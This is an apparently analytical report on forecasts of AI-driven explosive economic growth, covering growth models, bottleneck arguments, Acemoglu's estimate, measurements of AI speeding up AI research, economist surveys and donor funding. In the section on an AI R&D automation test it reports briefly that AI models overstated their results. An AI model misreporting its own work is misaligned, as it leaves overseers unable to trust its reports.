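One way to see why is to imagine doubling everything the economy can build. The extra machines and AI workers multiply output by 2^*β*, and the extra research eventually multiplies technology by 2^(*λ ÷ φ*). If output more than doubles as a result, the economy can then invest more relative to what it has already built, and growth speeds up.

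| What the economy can build | β | Return to research | Sum | Output after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines but not workers | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1.5 times |
| Machines and AI workers, with important inputs still fixed | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 2 times |
| Machines and AI workers, with nothing important fixed | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 2.5 times |

The first row is generous because it lets research effort double even though people still do the research. In the second row, land and other inputs in fixed supply could have a weight of up to 32% in production before growth stopped accelerating.

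However, accelerating growth can take a long time to become explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu approximate the path by making the yearly increase in output proportional to output raised to the power 1.32. If growth were 3% when AI took over all work, it would then take about 94 years to reach 30%. The condition on returns to research therefore can't justify a forecast of explosive growth this century unless something also makes growth fast from the start.

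Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument tries to supply this. They hold technology constant and ask how quickly an economy could add AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

*cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)*

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Their estimate of the cost uses Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. A dollar of hardware performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year, so the hardware to match one brain cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saves 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country, just passes the test.

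The economy saves just enough to meet the condition for explosive growth. If an AI worker needed three times as much hardware, the economy would have to save 43% of its output, and if it needed ten times as much, all of it. Halving the cost of chips would lower the required saving rate to about 12%. The calculation also assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that each AI worker is as productive as an average American one. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers lower the predicted growth rate only slightly.

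### From equations to dates and odds

Roodman, working at Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to the world's output. The series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. His equation allows growth to rise with the size of the economy and adds random shocks, so each simulation produces a different possible history. In one run, growth takes off by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

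The median simulation starting from 2019 reaches infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers random shocks and errors in fitting the curve, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong, which is the larger worry. When Roodman used the model to predict output at each date from earlier data alone, it underestimated the speed of the industrial revolution. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model would predict.

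Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as a sign that an economy with this kind of feedback is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then crashed. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median year of 2047 and contrasts it with the more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. The curve contains no information about AI that would help someone choose between the two.

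In a 2021 report, Davidson gave weight to both the long acceleration of growth and the steady growth since 1900. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every economist thought it 90% likely that average growth per person to 2100 would be below 5% a year. But the survey included neither the longer history nor a question about AI. Davidson also noted that many economists explain the industrial revolution as a single change, such as a shift to production methods that needed less land. If they are right, history is a weaker guide to how AI would affect growth.

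Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and found none decisive. They thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were "about even", but warned against high confidence. Since that estimate requires both events, the chance of explosive growth given widespread automation must be at least about half. Davidson put the corresponding chance at one in three or higher.

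| Work | Main result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer (1993) | Population growth rises with population | National Science Foundation fellowship |
| Roodman (2020) | Median date for infinite output of 2047, if the old pattern holds | Open Philanthropy, his employer |
| Davidson (2021) | At least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | Open Philanthropy, Davidson's employer |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | About even odds by 2100 | Open Philanthropy, as a funder of the project |

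One donor paid for all three of the more recent estimates. Davidson advised on the 2023 review and built on Roodman's work, so the three shouldn't count as independent. But the equations behind them came from academics with other funders, and anyone can check the algebra. The donor's researchers mostly added judgments about whether AI would meet the equations' assumptions.

### The bottleneck case

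The best-known economic argument against explosive growth comes from a paper that Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones wrote for a 2017 NBER conference. In their model, production requires many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Automating most of these tasks therefore raises output less than one might expect, because the remaining tasks limit how much can be produced.

A version with two equally important tasks shows how this works. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be the amounts of each task that get done. Output is:

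*Y = [½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

The symbol *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. When it is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes:

*Y = 2 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)*

Suppose both tasks start at 1 and AI then takes over the first.

| Amount of task 1 | Output | Share of spending on task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
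| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

Making the first task unlimited only doubles output because, as the last column shows, its price collapses as it becomes abundant, and people spend nearly all their money on the second task. If all the workers from the first task moved to the second and doubled its output, total output would double again but still have a limit.

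In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Ben Jones gives the example of a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine in 2018. Farming once made up about half of American output, but its share is now a couple of percent because food became so cheap. Jones also notes that the cost of computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet growth in the wider economy has not sped up. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse.

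The limit depends heavily on the elasticity, *σ*. If people keep a share *h* of the tasks, AI does an unlimited amount of the others, and no workers change jobs, output can rise by at most a factor of *h*^(−*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*)).

| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 0.37 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
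| 1% | 15 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Jones's 50% gain from automating half of all tasks implies an elasticity of about 0.37, while Davidson's fourfold gain implies two-thirds. Both called their number standard, but the difference determines whether something close to an economic revolution is possible while people still do a tenth of the work. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit on the gain. Economists estimate these values from past changes in prices and technology, which are a weak basis for predicting an economy where AI does 90% of the work.

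Bottlenecks can also slow the search for ideas. Jones pointed out that a theory has to fit the facts, and collecting facts takes time. If a brilliant AI system concluded that it needed a larger particle collider to choose between its theories, scientists would still have to build one.

Davidson replied that output could rise a great deal before the limits took hold. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people already consumed $1 million. If AI let everyone consume that much, output would rise a hundredfold. Jones answered that this was a different argument, about poor people catching up with rich ones, and that bad government is a major reason they haven't caught up already. Davidson thought AI could supply the skilled work that poor countries lack, and noted that skilled people who move there often earn high salaries. Those salaries are evidence that a lack of skills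 explains part of the gap, but corrupt courts could still keep AI workers from being productive.

Jones and Davidson ended up closer than their first positions suggest. Jones found a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, more plausible than a sustained one, since a century of it would multiply income by about 250 billion. Davidson agreed that longer periods were less plausible, at least for human consumption. Output that includes things made for robots and AI systems might keep growing fast for longer. Whether a forecast is about total output or human consumption matters to a donor, because an economy could grow at 30% while people's own consumption rose much more slowly.

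### Ten times faster, or three points faster

Supporters of explosive growth often argue that growth has risen tenfold before, from about 0.3% a year to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, would have a precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends almost entirely on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same argument would give a precedent for 300% growth. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case, growth has risen by only about 3 percentage points, far less than the 27 points needed to go from 3% to 30%.

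Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive and said the argument now carried less weight, but imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One argues that it could, because growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%. The other replies that it has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd. The first economist would have been right. Davidson also suggested counting an ancient growth rate only if it had lasted for several doublings of the economy, which rules out ratios based on a rate near zero.

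The reply rebuts the claim that 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened. It doesn't show that such growth is likely, and Davidson didn't claim that it did. The case for 30% growth has to rest on the mechanism, which depends on whether AI can do the remaining tasks.

### Newer models with the same open question

Trammell and Korinek's survey, published in its current form in 2025, covers growth models with very different outcomes. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's description of an earlier version, these range from a moderate speed-up to infinite output in finite time, depending on how well machines replace workers, how many tasks they take over and how much they help with research. The survey is therefore more useful for seeing which assumptions lead to which outcomes than for forecasting growth.

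Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, combines several of these elements. In GATE, investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which increase the compute available to AI. More compute automates a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Investors also anticipate automation, so they may spend more before it arrives. Users can change the inputs and see how growth responds.

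GATE improves on older growth models by calculating AI progress within the model instead of taking it as an input. For example, a user can ask how a fall in chip spending would delay automation. But someone still has to choose how much compute it takes to automate each further share of tasks, which Cotra found very hard to estimate in Bio Anchors. They also have to choose the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A detailed model can make it easier to see which guesses matter, but it can't replace them with evidence.

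### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on the loop now comes from inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt by outsiders to measure it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

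The main measure was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Some staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, up to 12 times according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered quickly.

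OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives more detail on what the AI systems do, based on its researchers' use of coding agents. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used $23,000 worth of agents a day. A company can therefore now buy part of *R* in the idea equation instead of hiring people to supply it.

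Inventing a new method seems to be harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which AI models tried to improve the training of other models. Their attempts were compared with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen this technique. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The models also overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the technique, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The test used only one technique for comparison, and its results are likely to date quickly.

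These findings can all be true if AI does a growing share of research tasks while people still do the ones that matter most. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. The bottleneck formula applies inside a laboratory too. If agents could do unlimited work on half of all research tasks and the elasticity were 0.5, research would only double in speed until the agents could do more of the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) similarly warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its counts of code and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks.

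If the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, according to a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra now works at METR but was not part of the project. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers. Under the idea equation, progress then speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *φ*, meaning that the return to research is above 1. The estimate for the American economy, 0.32, is far too low, but ideas may be easier to find in AI software. Outsiders can't tell from METR's report whether they are, because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and most of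 the other evidence METR found most useful.

### From AI research to the whole economy

Faster AI research supports one part of the explosive growth argument, the step from AI systems to new ideas. That step was speculative when Davidson wrote in 2021, but measurements now support it. Someone who thought explosive growth was unlikely mainly because they doubted that AI could help with research should now give it a higher probability.

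The evidence is much less relevant to the step from better AI to higher total output. Suppose AI and everything closely tied to it made up 1% of the world economy and doubled every year, while the rest grew at 3%. World growth would rise to only about 4% in the first year. It would reach 30% once the fast sector made up about 28% of the economy, which would take between five and six years if prices stayed the same. But Jones argues that prices would fall. Computing has grown very quickly for decades, and falling prices have kept its share of the economy small.

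A benchmark score is also a poor measure of how many jobs AI can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. When a senior researcher at Epoch made an earlier attempt in February, AI failed every task, although the tasks were different. AI may therefore be improving quickly at office work too, even if its economic effects are growing more slowly than benchmark scores.

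People do all of this work at a computer. Jones's list of likely bottlenecks included physical work such as generating electricity, mining and fixing broken windows. If AI can't do such work, people will still have to do it, and it will limit total output. Anthropic's and OpenAI's research records contain almost no evidence about whether machines can do it, or how soon.

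## Whether donors neglected economists who expect smaller effects

Many economists who study AI start from the tasks that make up people's jobs, rather than using the kind of growth model that AI risk donors paid for. The best known of them, Daron Acemoglu, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity less over ten years than productivity usually rises in one. Donors asked some skeptical economists for comments and forecasts but seem to have given them very little money.

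### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labor economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payments and explains the accounts to the owner. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop this task-based approach, in which a new technology may take over some of the bookkeeper's tasks or make the bookkeeper faster at others. It may also create new tasks, such as checking an AI system's entries for mistakes.

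Automation lowers demand for the people who used to do a task. But it also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and companies may need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks also add demand for workers. A technology that raises output can therefore raise or lower wages, depending on which effects are larger.

This approach suits the near future, because researchers can look up which tasks today's AI can do. Growth theorists more often assume that AI can do almost everything and work out the consequences.

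### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which appeared in the journal Economic Policy in 2025, applies the task-based approach to the American economy. It estimates the effect on total factor productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The formula is short:

*productivity gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks*

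The reasoning is the same as for a single company. If a task makes up 5% of a company's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.5%. Economists call the version for a whole economy Hulten's theorem, and it works well for small changes. Acemoglu built each of the two terms from two other numbers:

*share of output: 19.9% exposed to AI × 23% profitable to automate = 4.6%*

*cost saving: 27% of labor costs × 53.5% of costs that go to labor = 14.4%*

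*productivity gain: 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years*

Acemoglu's first draft put the effect at 0.71%. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, warned readers that this was the total for the decade, or about 0.07% a year. The blogger would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, ten times as much. Acemoglu thought even his own figure might be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for the many other tasks that depend on context and have no such measure lowered the draft's estimate to less than 0.55%.

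### How the inputs look now

The 19.9% comes from ratings of which tasks a 2023 language model could help people do in half the time. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) draws on the same research but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, which gives 42% of jobs. The ratings predate agents that work alone for hours, so they are now too low for work at a computer.

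The 23% estimate was the weakest input from the start. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to build and train a separate system for each use. One language model can do many tasks with little preparation, so automation should be profitable for a larger share of tasks.

The 27% is the average result of two experiments with early AI tools, one on professional writing and one on customer support. Acemoglu included the last input, labor's share of costs, because he assumed that AI saves labor but not buildings or machines.

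The table shows how the estimate changes when the doubtful inputs rise. The last row treats Penn Wharton's share of jobs as a share of output, so it is only a rough guide.

| Inputs | Gain over ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| All exposed tasks are profitable to automate | 2.9% | 0.28 points |
| The same, and AI saves twice as much labor | 5.7% | 0.56 points |
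| The same, and 42% of output is affected | 12% | 1.15 points |

The last row would roughly double normal productivity growth for a decade, about as large an effect as economists attribute to major inventions, but still far below explosive growth. Even if AI did all human work for free, production costs would fall only by labor's share, 53.5%, so the same spending would buy 2.15 times as much. Over ten years, that is growth of about 8% a year. Better inputs can therefore make Acemoglu's estimate many times larger without bringing it close to 30%.

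### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's estimate differs from those of growth theory mostly because of what he excluded. In his formula, AI makes existing tasks cheaper once, and growth then returns to normal. He left out new tasks, some of which he noted could be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. He also left out AI's effect on research, which he thought was unlikely to matter much within ten years.

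*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the growth theorists' objection. It argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits the most important channels, and that even a modest change in how scientists work could double the rate of productivity growth. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year and AI raised that to 2%, the economy would be about 10% more productive after a decade than it would otherwise have been. That gain, from a single channel Acemoglu set aside, is roughly 16 times his estimate.

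Acemoglu's decision to leave out AI's effect on research now looks worse than any of his inputs. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's picture of AI as a tool for writing and customer support. But his forecast covers the whole economy into the 2030s, and faster AI research has not yet had a visible effect at that scale.

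Other economists using similar methods had already reached larger estimates than Acemoglu's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and economists at the OECD estimate 0.25 to 0.6 points. Penn Wharton projects that AI will make productivity and output 1.5% higher by 2035. Economists can therefore use the task-based approach without reaching Acemoglu's conclusion, and a donor who had read only his paper would have had a poor idea of what labor economists think.

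### Code that developers write and code that they ship

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so their output is a good test of whether savings on tasks lead to more finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's usage records to see when each person adopted an AI tool. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

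They studied tools that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Commits, the small batches of changes that developers save, rose by about 40% with the first kind of tool, 140% after adding the second and 180% with all three. The effect shrank at each step toward a finished product.

| Measure of output | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
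|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, lower than any value Ben Jones and Davidson argued over. If that figure held across the economy and people still did a tenth of all tasks, the total gain would be limited to a little over twofold. But the estimate comes from software teams that had only recently adopted these tools. Teams may reorganize, and better agents may take over more of the reviewing.

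The results also bear on the 27% labor saving that Acemoglu assumed. If a developer releases 1.3 times as much software in the same hours, each release takes 23% less labor. Measuring commits instead would give a saving of 64%. So the tools of 2026 are far better than those in the two experiments he used, but the saving per release is close to his figure. However, releases can differ in quality and size, and the study has only indirect evidence on quality.

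The gains shrank further once software reached customers. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but people did not spend more time on new apps in any of the four marketplaces studied, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may be where much of the benefit lies. In September 2026 MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, quoted him as saying that developers tell him work that used to take a day now takes minutes. Those accounts and the 30% figure can both be accurate.

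### Jobs and productivity statistics

The evidence on employment was still mixed in early 2026, when Karger and colleagues reviewed it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Older workers saw little effect. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which would fit with companies hiring fewer beginners and relying more on experienced staff.

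Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at companies that had adopted generative AI. This seriously weakens the claim that AI caused the decline, since companies that don't use AI have no obvious reason to replace beginners with it. They might still hire fewer people because they expect to automate soon or because the economy is weaker. Another study found that the mix of occupations in the American economy had stayed broadly stable.

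National statistics showed no boom either. In the five years to 2025, US total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year and output by 2.4%. A five-year average is slow to reveal a change, because one extra percentage point of growth in a single year raises it by only 0.2 points. The figures count against a large economic acceleration before 2026, but the 0.07 extra points a year that Acemoglu predicted would be too small to detect in them or to distinguish from an effect several times larger.

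The statistics may also understate the effect. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, whose paper Agrawal and colleagues included in the NBER volume, argued that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, misses free digital products and improvements in the quality of personalized services. If so, someone who replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot may be better off while measured output falls.

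### What 69 economists expect

Karger and colleagues also carried out the most detailed study of what economists predict. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran it with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

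Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, describes the participants as "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the study's group of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in the profession's top journals. About 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. The researchers gave more weight to economists whose experience level or continent had a lower response rate, but people willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may still differ from those who aren't.

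Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. The agents of late 2026 are already close to this level. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, a moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They then forecast American economic growth overall and in each scenario.

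| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same after rapid AI progress | 10th to 90th percentile after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI companies and policy organizations | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

No group forecast growth near 30%, although some individuals forecast well above 10%. The economists were less skeptical than Acemoglu. They expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 2.5% if AI progressed rapidly, compared with about 1% now. With rapid progress, they also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and the researchers attributed roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI. Some of the decline could be voluntary. The economist Basil Halperin suggested in Understanding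 AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* that people might choose to work much less if AI made everything very cheap.

A growth theorist will find 3.5% growth hard to reconcile with AI that outperforms people at most work. In explaining their forecasts, the economists most often cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. The survey's instructions told them that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI. As the researchers acknowledge, the survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have kept the forecasts too close to the past.

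The study's most useful result for a donor is its breakdown of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for more than 80% of the variation. Disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress for only 0.3%. The true gap between these two kinds of disagreement is probably smaller, because two people who both chose "rapid" may have imagined different systems. But when another panel raised its odds of rapid progress in February 2026, its economic forecasts barely changed.

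### Whom the donors paid

AI risk donors sought skeptical opinions. Davidson thanks four university economists for commenting on the report on explosive growth: Ben Jones, Charles Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl. One reviewer spent about seven hours on it and agreed that AI could cause explosive growth for a time, but doubted that it would last. Another objected that the report moved too easily from models of productivity to claims about total output.

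Six other people reviewed drafts in depth. At least four of them have worked for Open Philanthropy or an organization it funded, or have received a grant from an AI risk donor. None of the grants described in earlier sections went to the four university economists for further work on their objections.

| Kind of economics | Support from AI risk donors | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Growth models of advanced AI | Davidson's and Roodman's salaries, modeling at Epoch AI, part of $17.6 million for the Global Priorities Institute | Universities, National Science Foundation |
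| Wider economics of transformative AI | About $611,000 in dedicated grants and gifts | Sloan Foundation, Microsoft, universities |
| Work on bottlenecks by Ben Jones | Published his review; no research grant in the records above | University post, NBER conference |
| Task-based estimates by Acemoglu and Penn Wharton | None in the records above | Universities |
| Measurement of AI's effect on software output | None for Demirer and colleagues | A Wharton research institute, the Chicago AI Incubator |
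| Economists' forecasts | Karger and colleagues' study | Staff time from the Chicago Fed and universities |

Some of the money in the first two rows went to people who do not expect explosive growth. Ben Garfinkel criticized the use of ancient growth data while he was at an institute that Open Philanthropy funded. Matt Clancy, who ran Open Philanthropy's program on innovation policy, put the chance of explosive growth at only 10% to 20% even after AI had spread throughout the economy. His opponent in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, put it at 65%. AI risk donors also supported some labor research indirectly. Sam Manning, who studied the clerical workers least able to adapt to AI, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which several of them fund.

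The donors didn't screen out people who doubted their forecasts, but they funded doubters who already belonged to the donors' own organizations and mostly asked the others for a few hours of their time. Karger and colleagues paid 69 economists $100 an hour for five to ten hours each, a total of between $34,500 and $69,000. Epoch AI received $47.8 million. A fee for a forecast pays for an economist's present opinion but not for the research that might change it, which a grant for two or three years could fund.

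### Whether skeptics needed the money

These economists already had salaries, data and other funders. Demirer and colleagues completed a very large study without funding from AI risk donors. Acemoglu easily found readers for his estimate, and other funders support his classroom pilot. So a donor who looks for neglected work could reasonably leave labor economics alone. The Global Priorities Institute gave much the same reason for its own choice of topics.

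The defense is convincing for research on today's jobs, but weaker for research on bottlenecks, which Ben Jones and Davidson disagreed about in 2021. Universities and governments had little reason to pay for research on AI that did not exist yet. Jones eventually wrote about bottlenecks for the NBER conference in 2025, and found that AI able to do a wide range of research tasks would speed up innovation more than AI that was very good at a few. A grant in 2021 might have produced some of that work several years sooner, and the donor already had Jones's objections in writing.

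It could also have paid for measurements. Demirer and colleagues had unusually good records of each stage of software production, and few other industries keep comparable ones. Building similar records for law firms, hospitals or drug companies would take years, and they are most useful if they begin before AI spreads. Judging by the survey, such studies would do more to settle arguments about growth in the next few years than another forecast of AI's abilities. A donor who mainly wants to know when AI could become dangerous might still prefer the forecast.

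## Whether forecasts and compute trends were accurate and changed decisions

A donor who pays for a forecast needs it to be roughly right and to change what somebody does. By late 2026, enough time had passed to check some of the forecasts AI risk donors had funded. Forecasters did fairly well on ordinary short-run questions but repeatedly underestimated AI progress, the subject that mattered most to these donors. Epoch AI's measurements of compute proved more accurate. There is little public evidence that either kind of work changed decisions.

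### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and the others were superforecasters, who had good records on questions about the near future. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its four stages rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Some of the 172 questions were about 2024 and others about 2030, 2050 or 2100, so the institute can eventually test whether people who are right about the near future are also right about later decades.

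The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. The organizers paid people for persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. One participant later complained that others wrote hasty notes and that feedback often took more than a week.

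These medians depend partly on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out. The format of a question can also change the answers. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on people used to working with probabilities, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

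Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
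| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the trend rule, which a donor could have applied at almost no cost.

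The institute had hoped that short-run results would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on existential risk. An Epoch AI researcher who analyzed a separate survey of AI forecasts for 2025 similarly found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Scoring rules also work poorly for rare events. Under the Brier rule, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. If humanity survives to 2100, an extinction estimate of 1% will score 0.0001 and one of 6% will score 0.0036, a difference that the score on one ordinary election question could easily outweigh.

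A donor may not need to settle the disagreement before funding work on AI risk. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 30 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. That would be enough for many donors, so the tournament's best-known numbers probably mattered less to their decision than the effort put into them suggests.

### What the expert panel expected

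The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

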